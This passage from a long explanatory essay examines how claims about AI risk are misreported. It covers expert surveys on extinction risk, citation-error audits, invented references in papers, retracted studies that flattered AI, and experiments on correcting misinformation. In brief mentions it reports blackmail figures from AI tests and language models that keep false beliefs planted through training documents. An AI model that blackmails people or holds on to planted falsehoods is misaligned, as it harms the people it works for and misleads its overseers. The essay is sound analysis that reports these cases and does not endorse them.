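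Sundin was right that the outcomes question also let people express hope. 20% of them put the chance of an extremely good result at 50% or more, while 9% did so for an extremely bad one. A writer could have used the same data for an equally striking optimistic headline.

He also recommended that Tegmark and Harris check their facts with AI. His example was a chatbot that had warned him it could not find a report he was citing. He explains in a footnote that the report was from 2022 and the chatbot's data ended in 2021.

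### The 2023 survey

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, with six publication venues instead of two. It wrote to about 20,000 people and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. The new survey included an added version of the general question with a limit of 100 years. Each respondent got the outcomes question and one of the other three. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, presented the results in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

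| Question | 2022: answers and median | 2023: answers and median | 2023: share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes ("extremely bad") | 559, 5% | 2,704, 5% | 38% |
| General (extinction or disempowerment) | 149, 5% | 1,321, 5% | 47% |
| Control (the same, from failure to control AI) | 162, 10% | 661, 10% | 51% |
| General, within 100 years | not asked | 655, 5% | 41% |

The control question received four times as many answers as before and gave nearly the same result, which is evidence that the original figure of half was not an accident of a small sample. The figure from the outcomes question changed more, falling from 48% to 38%.

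Critics also objected to the survey's wording. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich said he declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected to being told to assume that machines will outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the survey did not say how AI would cause extinction.

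Only the outcomes question contains the assumption that Dietterich disliked, and it produced the lowest share of the four. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that all four wordings gave medians of 5% or 10%, so the result does not depend on one phrase. This is a good answer to the complaint about wording, but it does not address the complaint about who took part, because all four results come from the same pool of volunteers.

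With a response rate of 15%, the responses alone barely narrow down what share of everyone invited would have answered the control question with 10% or more. That share would be about 8% if all the nonrespondents would have answered below 10%, and about 93% if they would all have answered 10% or more. Self-selection can also be strong. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a public event on AI risk at Harvard began, the audience's median answer to an adapted version of the general question was about 50%.

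AI Impacts tried to avoid attracting that kind of crowd by describing the topic in its invitation as "the future of AI progress" and offering $50. The team also looked up 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not, to compare them. Women, industry employees and highly cited authors had responded less often. So had people in Asia, but researchers who had studied there gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower response rate would lower the result. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median was still 5%.

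This last check is the most convincing, but it concerns the median, and the famous claim is about the share who said 10% or more. In a table by Grace and colleagues, 34% of respondents who had thought little about the subject, and 71% of those who had thought a lot, put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 38% for the whole sample. If the table and the 38% were both right, almost nobody who had thought a moderate amount about the subject could have gone above 10%.

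The low response rate leaves the exact share uncertain, but the survey still has some value. Only a few people would be worried overall if the 85% who did not respond thought very differently from those who did, and the checks found no sign of that.

The researchers' guesses may also be unreliable. Grace and colleagues warn that AI experts are not experts in forecasting. They cite a study in which members of the public gave estimates of AI risk nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of other rare events. Tegmark compared the survey to half of all astronomers seeing a 10% chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, but astronomers, unlike AI researchers, could calculate the asteroid's path. AI Impacts also concedes that "risk of extinction" can mislead as a summary, since nobody knows how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction.

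### Retellings of the newer figures

Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* made the reverse of Tegmark's mistake. It reported a 5% chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", which pairs the control question's wording with the median of the other three. The control question's median was 10%, so the article understates the answer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4% for extinction within 100 years and cites Wikipedia. A mean is legitimate, but very high answers raise it, and here it is nearly three times the median. Grace and colleagues also err, writing "at least a 10% chance" in their abstract but "greater than" in a later passage. The later wording would exclude everyone who answered exactly 10%.

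People with strong views can still quote the survey correctly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for halting the race to build superintelligence, yet it uses 38%, the lowest of the four shares. It attributes the figure to "survey respondents" and keeps the assumption about machines that outperform humans.

Language models have also been asked the general question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) covers 241 models from 33 developers. The 10% in its title is twice the researchers' median and matches the number in the famous claim, but the match does not show where the models got the figure.

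AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in late October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick the three areas of risk that concerned them most over five years. Its percentages cannot update the older figures, because choosing a top concern is different from giving a probability. Overreliance on AI, for example, ranked eighth by concern and twentieth by severity.

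### September 2026

Individual researchers brought extinction odds to a far larger audience. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post on X that accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%.

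Hubinger's number sounds like the survey's, but it is one person's estimate and covers only extinction within ten years. Axios listed it with a 25% estimate from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had spoken only of things going "really, really badly". The article also explains that people inside a lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as they would the odds of a plane crash.

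In *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Axios wrote that researchers had that Tuesday "publicly acknowledged" a "non-zero chance" of human extinction. That wording greatly understates "over 10%", and it makes the admission sound new, though AI Impacts had been publishing such numbers for years. Other figures came with conditions that are easy to omit. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman mentions one researcher's estimate of 50%, with no stated time limit, and another's of 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

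Averaging such estimates does not give the view of "AI researchers" as a group, and even the survey describes only the people who answered it. Fifteen percent of the invited researchers took AI Impacts' October 2023 survey. Of those who did, 38% to 51%, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance of human extinction or a comparably bad outcome from advanced AI at 10% or more.

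## Citation studies: how often sources are misreported

Since the 1980s, medical researchers have picked references from journal articles, usually at random, and checked whether each source supports the sentence that cites it. Nearly all of these audits cover medical journals, so their error rates apply to writing about AI only by analogy.

### How researchers score a quotation

The audits look for quotation errors, in which the cited source does not support the claim, whether the author quoted the source or paraphrased it. They do not count misspelt names or wrong page numbers. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) gives examples of a major and a minor error from a 1985 audit. In the major error, authors claimed that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, but their sources did not mention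 the condition. In the minor one, authors wrote of 42 patients where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

Many auditors also count secondary quotations, in which an author cites a review article for a finding that the review took from somewhere else. The reader has to look up another paper to find the data, and the review may have misreported the finding.

Scoring citations takes judgement, and raters don't always agree. Agreement between raters averaged 0.73 in the seven studies that measured it, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters seem to agree less about minor errors. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) mentions one audit in which agreement on minor errors was only 0.26.

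He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding before verifying*, scored 1,444 citations in information science using a six-label scheme that distinguishes types of mistakes. The table applies these labels to claims that cite AI Impacts' 2022 survey. Tristan Harris made the "partially supported" claim, and the other claims were invented as examples.

| Label | Example of a claim that cites the survey | Grade |
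|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | GPT-4 can write working software | Major error |
| Peripheral | Most AI researchers want a pause in AI development | Major error |
| Misreported | The median answer to the control question was 50% | Major error |
| Contradicted | No respondent gave extinction a chance above 5% | Major error |
| Partially supported | Half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction from loss of control | Minor error |
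| Accurate | Half of the 162 people who answered the control question gave at least 10% | None |

Most of the distorted narratives in the case histories, such as the headline figure of 84% for blackmail, would count as minor errors under this scheme, because the source supports part of the claim and the writer stretched it. A study can therefore find few major errors even when there is a lot of distortion. Schemes also grade errors differently. He and colleagues treat a wrong number as a major error, while many medical auditors would call a small numerical error minor.

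### Error rates in medical journals

Jergas and Baethge pooled 28 audits in 2015 and estimated that 25.4% of references had a problem of some kind, or 21.5% excluding secondary quotations. They estimated that 11.9% had a major error. At that rate, about six references in an article with 50 would not support the claim they are cited for at all.

For the 2025 update, Baethge and Jergas added 18 studies, bringing the total to 46 studies and 32,074 quotations. They estimated that 16.9% of quotations contained an error (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%) and 8.0% contained a major error (6.4% to 10.0%), both lower than their previous estimates.

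The lower rate comes from a change in method rather than from more accurate citation. Many audits had reported only how many references they checked, so Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of quotations from the studies that had counted them, in which articles cited each reference 1.56 times on average. This increased the denominator and lowered the error rate. When they recalculated the original 28 studies in the same way, the total error rate fell from 25.4% to 17.0%. They found no trend in either total or major errors in quotations published between 1984 and 2022.

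The adjustment may overcorrect. In the studies that needed no adjustment, the total error rate was 21.5% and the major-error rate was 10.5%. Results differ so much between audits that a new one could plausibly find a major-error rate from 2% to 26%.

Psychology seems to have a similar problem. Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025), in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, cite an audit of 3,347 claims in leading psychology journals. About 19% of the claims left out crucial nuances or misrepresented the source entirely.

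### Five retellings in a row

A claim about AI often passes through several writers, each relying on the one before. Suppose that a share r of these steps goes badly wrong and that the steps are independent of each other. All five steps in a chain are then sound with probability (1 − r)^5, so the chance of at least one bad step is

1 − (1 − r)^5

At the 2025 rate of major errors, r is 8% and the chance is 1 − 0.92^5, or about 34%. The chance would be about 10% if r were 2%, and about 78% if r were 26%.

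Errors at different steps are probably not independent, since writers may be more tempted to exaggerate a striking claim than a dull one. If errors cluster in some chains for this reason, fewer chains contain any. With five steps and an 8% error rate at each, the chance that a chain contains at least one error must be between 8% and 40%, however the errors are related. It is 8% if every chain has either five errors or none, and 40% if no chain has more than one.

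The 8% is harder to defend. It comes mostly from peer-reviewed articles in medical journals, and Baethge and Jergas excluded studies of quotations on the web. News stories and forum posts about AI often have no reviewer and no reference list to check. The formula also leaves out minor errors, which can add up over several steps, and corrections by writers who go back to the original. The 34% only illustrates how quickly a modest error rate accumulates and is not an estimate of the share of AI stories that are wrong.

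### How citation creates authority

A literature can mislead even when every quotation in it is accurate, because authors choose which papers to cite. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Steven Greenberg (2009) traced one belief through 242 medical papers and the 675 citations between them. The belief was that in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures them.

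Greenberg compared ten papers that contained original data. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the belief, and two of these probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. Three of those six came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the others, out of the thousands of fibres in a typical sample. The four supportive papers received 94% of the citations and the six critical ones received 6%, although nobody published a rebuttal of the critical data.

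Review articles then amplified the belief. Greenberg counted citation paths, chains in which one paper cites a second, the second cites a third, and so on. By 2007 there were 220,553 supportive paths. That count is inflated because a new paper that cites a review adds all the chains that already lead out of that review. Of all paths, 95% ran through four reviews, all by the same research group and none with original data on the question. Citations of the tank story have a similar weakness.

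Some authors also presented guesses as facts. One paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later paper cited it when stating as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Nine of the 37 citations for this point about timing were to papers that did not discuss timing. In another case, researchers found the protein in a few fibres of two patients and in no fibres of three others, yet three later papers cited this result as support for the belief.

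Greenberg also simulated what would have happened if every paper that endorsed the belief had cited the critical evidence available at the time. In the simulation, five of the six critical papers ranked among the authorities in the network. He measured authority with a method related to those search engines use to rank web pages, so one-sided linking could probably give a claim about AI a similar advantage in search results.

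This evidence covers one belief in one specialty, so it cannot show how common the pattern is. It does show that the medical audits miss selective citation, because an author who accurately cites the four supportive papers and ignores the rest has made no quotation error.

### Following an intermediary

Chen and colleagues used software to compare a much larger set of sentences, about 13 million pairs. Each pair had a sentence from a citing paper and a finding from the paper it cited. A trained model scored how closely the two agreed, from 1 for completely different claims to 5 for identical ones. Authors rarely indicate which sentence they are citing, so the team kept the best match in the cited paper. Most pairs scored around 3.5.

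The team compared about 50,000 pairs of papers from the same field and year to find out whether intermediaries matter. Both papers in a pair cited the same claim from the same original, but one also cited an intermediary, a third paper that had cited the original. The papers that cited an intermediary scored 0.06 points lower on average. When the intermediary had reported the original less faithfully, the paper citing it tended to as well.

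Chen and colleagues call this the "telephone effect". A difference of 0.06 is tiny on a scale from 1 to 5. The team also could not assign authors to read an intermediary, so the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, authors who cite more of the literature may summarise each paper more loosely. The team warns that its score is not a rate of miscitation, since a fair generalisation can lower it too.

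Small changes in wording can still do a lot of damage. Chen and colleagues describe a 1980 letter which reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients treated with opioids. By 2017, over 600 publications had cited it, and fewer than 20% of them mentioned the hospital setting. The letter became part of the case that opioids were safe to prescribe, which contributed to the opioid epidemic. The blackmail headlines also left out essential context.

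Papers were also reported less accurately when they were older, came from outside the citing author's field, or were not free to read. AI research is mostly recent and free to read, which should reduce errors, but many people who write about it come from other fields.

### References to papers that do not exist

Language models have made another error more common, which is citing sources that auditors cannot trace. Jergas and Baethge deliberately excluded such references from the calculation in their 2015 meta-analysis.

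In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) searched the proceedings of four high-performance computing conferences for references whose titles did not exist at the cited place. They found none in the 2021 proceedings and 38 in the 2025 proceedings, spread across 13 of 353 papers. Some were reworded titles of real papers, and for others they found no similar paper. All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, but nobody disclosed using it for references, so Bienz and colleagues cannot prove that a chatbot invented any particular one.

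One of the missing titles turned up on ResearchGate, a site where anyone can create a profile and upload papers. The document had bulleted lists instead of paragraphs, and its figures were empty. Someone had uploaded it on the day of the citing paper's submission deadline, and the same profile has since added 40 similar papers. A web crawler that reached the page would find a document matching the reference.

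Papers at AI conferences also contain invalid references. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from AI and computer security venues. Software flagged 2,530 references, and 16 people checked those by hand, confirming 739 as invalid in 604 papers. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and was 1.61% in 2025. Some of the earlier cases are probably human mistakes, since the period begins before ChatGPT's release. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 affected papers at three language processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent, EMNLP 2025.

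Xu and colleagues also surveyed researchers and received 94 usable responses. Among authors, 41.5% admitted to copying reference entries without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. The sample is small, but the answers fit the results of *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It traced preprints (papers posted before peer review) from the biology site bioRxiv to their published versions, where 85.3% of the non-existent references remained.

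Zhao and colleagues analysed 111 million references. They estimated the number of fakes from how far the share of untraceable references had risen above its level before chatbots, rather than trying to identify each one. This comparison allows for typing mistakes and gaps in the databases. Their abstract gives "a conservative estimate of 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone", but their data end in August 2025. The body of the paper explains that the figure assumes the trend continued until December, an assumption that anyone quoting the abstract will probably leave out.

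The excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, the main site for AI preprints, and 0.27% in a sample of published biomedical papers. The rate of major quotation errors in the medical audits was 8.0%, roughly thirty times the biomedical figure. The methods differ too much for an exact ratio, but misreporting real papers appears to be much more common than citing nonexistent ones.

Bienz and colleagues expect fully invented references to disappear as models improve, because they could not get ChatGPT 5 to produce one. But *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that the number at SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education, rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Many of the 2026 authors probably wrote their papers in mid-2025, with older models, so later proceedings will be a better test of the prediction.

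Readers cannot use a fake reference to check a claim, though the claim may still be true. Once a paper with a fake reference is published, services such as Google Scholar may list the fake title, and careful authors who trust those services can copy it into their own papers.

### The pause letter and writing on AI risk

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter opened by claiming that extensive research had shown that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. One of the papers it cited was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the critique of large language models that gave rise to the slogan "stochastic parrots".

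Timnit Gebru, one of the paper's authors, objected at once. In posts quoted by ForkLog, she wrote that one of the biggest harms of language models comes from claiming they have human-competitive intelligence, and that the letter's authors "basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper". She and her three co-authors then issued a joint statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them.

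Gebru was right about part of the sentence. The paper doesn't support the idea that large language models have human-competitive intelligence, but it does argue that they can cause serious harm, which gives some support to a claim about risk. A rater who took the citation to cover the whole sentence could mark it as contradicted, a major error, while one who took it to cover only the existence of risks might call it partially supported. The letter also cited other works for the same sentence, and the citations may not all have been meant to support every part of it.

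Other objections were about priorities. Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the paper, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter treated questionable ideas as a given, and that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people don't have. Checking sources can't settle a disagreement about which dangers matter most. In its coverage of the dispute, Fox Business misdescribed the letter as a call for "a pause on AI research", which is much broader than the pause the letter asked for, on training systems above a certain level.

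One disputed footnote cannot show how often writers on AI risk misreport their sources. None of the audits described here sampled that literature, and perhaps no one has measured its quotation error rate yet. If the true rate were 8%, a random sample of 450 citations would be enough to estimate it to within about 2.5 percentage points. The sample would need to include citations by writers who play down the risks as well as by those who warn of them.

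### Two discredited studies that flattered AI

A writer can also mislead readers by faithfully reporting an unsound study. Two prominent studies of AI's benefits have turned out to be unsound.

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper about an AI tool at a US company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*, he reported that teams with the tool produced 44% more new materials, 39% more patent filings and 17% more product innovations. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists the *Economist*, the *Wall Street Journal*, the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service among those that cited the paper, which no journal had published.

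MIT disowned the paper on 16 May 2025. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), the university said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the veracity of the research. It did not explain what was wrong, citing student privacy law. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom Toner-Rodgers had thanked in a footnote, added that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion. They said they were speaking out because the paper, even unpublished, was affecting projections of what AI would do for science.

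The Decoder covered the original findings and also reported their collapse. In its article on the collapse, it stated as fact that only authors can ask arXiv to withdraw a paper, but MIT had written that this was "our understanding".

The second study is a meta-analysis of 51 studies, which Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published in May 2025 in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, a journal in Springer Nature's Nature Portfolio. They reported that ChatGPT had a large positive impact on students' learning. GovTech reports that they also suggested governments could introduce policies to promote its use in universities and secondary schools.

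The journal retracted the article on 22 April 2026. The notice gave only "concerns regarding discrepancies in the meta-analysis" as the reason, and according to TechSpot the publisher added that the authors had not responded to its letters. Alyssa Lawson and colleagues separately re-examined the studies behind this meta-analysis and another one, according to NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado. They concluded that most of the studies had not properly compared students who used ChatGPT with students who did not. If the two groups were also taught differently, ChatGPT may not explain the difference in their results.

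MIT and the journal withdrew their support for particular evidence, but neither case shows that AI is useless in the laboratory or the classroom. A writer who cites the retraction as proof that ChatGPT doesn't help students learn makes the opposite error.

Some coverage of the retraction also made a small error about where the paper was published. 404 Media's *'Nature' Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* attributed it to *Nature*, a far more prestigious journal that had not published it. A version reposted by NEPC has the corrected headline *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*. Riedman Report's *Retracted study claimed ChatGPT helps students learn* also calls the study "a Nature paper", while complaining that the retraction was "barely a whisper" compared with the attention the original received.

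The available citation counts don't show whether the retraction had any effect, because none of them separates citations made before the retraction on 22 April from those made after it. Riedman Report gives about 280 citations in the first year and over 500,000 reads. TechSpot gives 262 citations in Springer Nature's own journals and more than 500 overall. The counts probably differ because they come from different databases. In July 2026, almost three months after the retraction, Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026) still gave a total of over 500. Even if researchers now cited the paper much less, it would still have influence, because the articles that already cite it remain online and some AI tools cite retracted papers as if they were sound.

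## Experiments on people: why corrected claims persist

Some people cite a retracted paper because they never saw the retraction. Others read and understand a correction but keep reasoning from the false claim. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect and have mostly studied it with invented news stories. None of the experiments described here tested a claim about AI, so the results apply to errors about AI only by analogy.

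### The warehouse fire

The best-known of these stories is about a fire at a stationery warehouse. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow used it in a 1988 study, and Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert adapted it for experiments that became famous through a 1994 paper. Their 1993 paper, *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, described two experiments of this kind.

In the first, 61 students read 13 short messages about the fire. The fourth said a short circuit in a closet had probably started it, and the fifth said the closet had reportedly held cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. Later messages mentioned oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes. In the eleventh, the police investigator who had reported the paint and gas said the closet had actually been empty.

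The students then wrote down what they remembered and what they thought was responsible for the fire. After ten minutes on another task, they answered ten questions about facts in the messages and ten that required inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions. A coder who didn't know which version each student had read counted the answers that fitted the paint and gas.

Students who had read the correction gave 3.40 such answers on average. A second group, which never received the correction, gave 3.88, and the difference was not statistically significant. Yet 80% of the corrected students remembered the correction. A third group read only that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders. They gave 1.13 such answers, although 80% of them could recall what the shop sold. Remembering the paint was therefore not enough to produce the effect unless the paint also explained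 the fire.

When asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13.1% of the students named the paint and gas, but 64.5% referred to them at least once without any sign of doubt. Both percentages cover all three groups, including students who never saw a correction, so they don't show how many corrected students did both. The gap between them is still a reason to measure belief in a claim separately from reliance on it, since a person may say the claim is false and still use it to answer a different question. For example, someone who knows that Colonel Hamilton withdrew his drone story might still think of it when judging whether armed drones are safe. Researchers have found comparable behaviour in language models trained on false documents.

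The second experiment tested whether a replacement explanation helps. Johnson and Seifert divided 81 students into four groups. Two groups read about petrol-soaked rags and suspicious steel drums, which pointed to arson.

| What the group read | Answers that fit paint and gas | Answers that fit arson | Direct references to paint and gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
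| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The last group never read about the paint but still scored 2.10, because the coder also counted answers that blamed carelessness. The plain correction removed about 8% of the answers above that baseline, and the correction with an alternative cause removed about 77%. These percentages are rough because each group had about 20 students. Students given the alternative cause still mentioned the paint and gas, as the last column shows.

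A plain correction sometimes works better than this. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, repeated one of the 1994 experiments online with 78 people. The plain correction clearly reduced references to the paint and gas, but the groups were too small to show whether adding arson helped further. According to their review, corrected readers in most such experiments still mention the false cause more often than people who never heard of it.

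### Failed updating and failed retrieval

One explanation is that readers build a mental model of the event and fail to update it fully. In the fire story, the paint accounts for the oily smoke and the gas for the explosions. If the closet was empty, both are left unexplained, and a reader who has to explain the explosions falls back on the gas unless the story gives another cause, such as arson.

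The other explanation is that readers remember both the claim and the correction, but a question about toxic fumes brings the paint to mind automatically, while recalling the correction takes effort. In the second fire experiment, 95% of the students who got the plain correction could recall it when asked, but they may not have thought of it when answering other questions.

The two explanations can both be true, and most results fit either. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate them. In it, 435 people read about a waterworks that shut down because of dead fish in the river. One reporter blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping chemicals, and another later said there was no evidence of this. Each reporter was either a reliable journalist or a blogger who had misled readers before.

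Just before reading each reporter's statement, half the participants learned how credible the reporter was. The others found out only after reading it and answering questions about how they understood the situation. About 45 minutes later, everyone rated statements such as "The riverside pharmaceutical company should take responsibility for the incident". If the effect arises during retrieval, credibility could influence both groups' ratings, since everyone knew it by then. If it arises when readers update their mental model, credibility should influence only the ratings of those who knew in advance.

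The reporters' credibility affected only the people who had known about it in advance. These people's understanding of the situation after the retraction fully accounted for the effect of the first reporter's credibility and partly accounted for the effect of the second's. Hey and colleagues take this as strong support for the updating account, although that account could not explain some of their other results. Their method may also have favoured the updating account, because the questions in the middle of the story encouraged people to build a detailed model of the situation.

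*To be continued* describes more recent theories in which people store and recall the retraction correctly but keep using the claim because of how they reason or what they want to believe. Some students given the fire story may also have doubted the correction because the investigator had already been wrong once. The effect is less consistent when no chain of causes is involved. *Did he or didn't he?* notes that experiments on people's impressions of others have found continued influence in some cases but not others.

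If the updating account is right, some errors about AI should be easier to correct than others. A correction to an outdated benchmark score usually includes the new score, which replaces the old one. A statement that an event never happened gives readers nothing to replace the story with unless it also explains where the story came from.

### How well corrections work

Johnson and Seifert's results came from small groups of students and a single story. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*. They found that corrections do not entirely remove the effect of misinformation, but the average remaining effect was small (a correlation of −0.05, where 0 means no effect). Corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from the same source as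 the false claim. They worked less well when the false claim came from a credible source, had been repeated before the correction, or had gone uncorrected for some time.

Corrections also moderately reduce belief in false claims. Walter and Murphy's *How to unring the bell* (2018), a meta-analysis of 65 effects, found an average correlation of 0.35 between receiving a correction and believing the claim less. The correlation was 0.48 for claims that researchers had made up, but only 0.14 for real-world misinformation. Errors about AI are real-world misinformation, so the lower figure is probably the better guide.

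*A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (2023), by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin, reached the more pessimistic conclusion that attempts to debunk such misinformation were "on average, not successful". After they fixed some coding errors, the average effect was d = 0.11, where d is the difference between groups in standard deviations, and the confidence interval included zero.

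Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this average pooled two different effects. Chan and Albarracin had counted how much a correction reduced belief as positive, and how much of the misinformation's influence remained afterwards as negative. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost gives zero, even though the dieter lost weight.

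Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, report that the first effect on its own was d = 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50). They defend the pooled figure as a test of whether corrections outweigh misinformation, and say they never claimed corrections had no effect. They add that only 28% of the experiments measured both effects, and that each effect alone showed signs of publication bias. These are reasonable grounds for calculating the pooled figure, but "not successful" is still a poor description of corrections that lowered belief by 0.39 standard deviations.

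The two sides also disagree about how other researchers cited the 2023 paper. Butler and colleagues estimated that 35% of citing papers, 18 of the 52 they reviewed, used it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect. Chan and Albarracin reviewed the same 52 and counted only six. One of the papers they cleared, by Albarracin and a co-author, says that the effect of the correction "did not achieve statistical significance", which the figure of 0.39 contradicts. Several other papers on the list had repeated the abstract, so an audit of quotation errors like those done in medicine would probably have passed them.

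Simmons advises against citing any of these averages, even his own, because the underlying studies differ so much. His advice also applies to the correlations from the other two meta-analyses. They all suggest that corrections help but don't fully remove the effect of the false claim, and none can predict how well a particular correction of an error about AI would work.

Outside the laboratory, corrections often have small effects. *The Small Effect of Short User Corrections on Misinformation* (2025) reports that short replies from other social media users changed beliefs only a little in Brazil, India and the UK, and that adding a link to a fact-check hardly helped. The benefit can also fade, though *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) found that simple reminders made it last longer. Conspiracy beliefs are harder to shift, but *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy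 debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026) describes a meta-analysis in which fact-checks and alternative explanations modestly reduced them.

Researchers have also begun to test corrections written with the help of AI. *Scalable Observed Correction With Generative AI* (2026) describes two experiments on which message features make people engage with such corrections of misinformation about HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. This is a different question from whether an AI corrects beliefs better than a person does.

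### Repetition and backfire

People tend to rate a statement as more truthful when they see it again, even if it plays no causal role in a story. This is the illusory truth effect. In a 1977 experiment, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino gave students 60 plausible statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart, and asked them to rate their confidence that each was true from 1 to 7. Twenty of the statements appeared in every session. Their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while ratings of the new statements stayed about the same. The effect appeared for both true and false statements.

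*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) gathered 182 studies with 31,184 participants. One common explanation for the effect is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* adds that people can remember a claim but forget where they read it or whether it was true. An error about AI that appears on a hundred websites could therefore become more believable to someone who reads several of them, even if all the sites copied the same article.

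A correction usually has to repeat the false claim, which led to a worry that corrections could backfire. The evidence is mostly against this. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, readers relied less on a retracted claim when the correction explicitly reminded them of it. The reminder probably helped them notice the contradiction.

The order of claim and fact also seems to matter little. Some guides recommend a "truth sandwich", which puts the false claim between two statements of the truth. *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* reports two experiments, with 1,046 people, that compared the sandwich with a correction that gives the false claim first. Both were highly effective against myths about cancer, and the sandwich worked no better, either immediately or after two weeks.

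A correction could also backfire if people defended their political side by believing the false claim more firmly. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported this in 2010 for American conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 participants and found none that backfired. *Vaccination against misinformation* also mentions experiments in which a retraction increased reliance on the claim, along with later work that disputes them. Corrections may still backfire occasionally, but fear of this is not a good reason to leave an error about AI uncorrected.

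### True and false stories on Twitter

Laboratory experiments control what people read. On social media, it depends on what others share. In the best-known study of this, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, examined about 126,000 cascades on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. A cascade is one original tweet and all its retweets, so a rumour that ten people post independently makes ten cascades. (The paper's abstract calls the 126,000 cascades "stories", which overstates the number of separate claims.)

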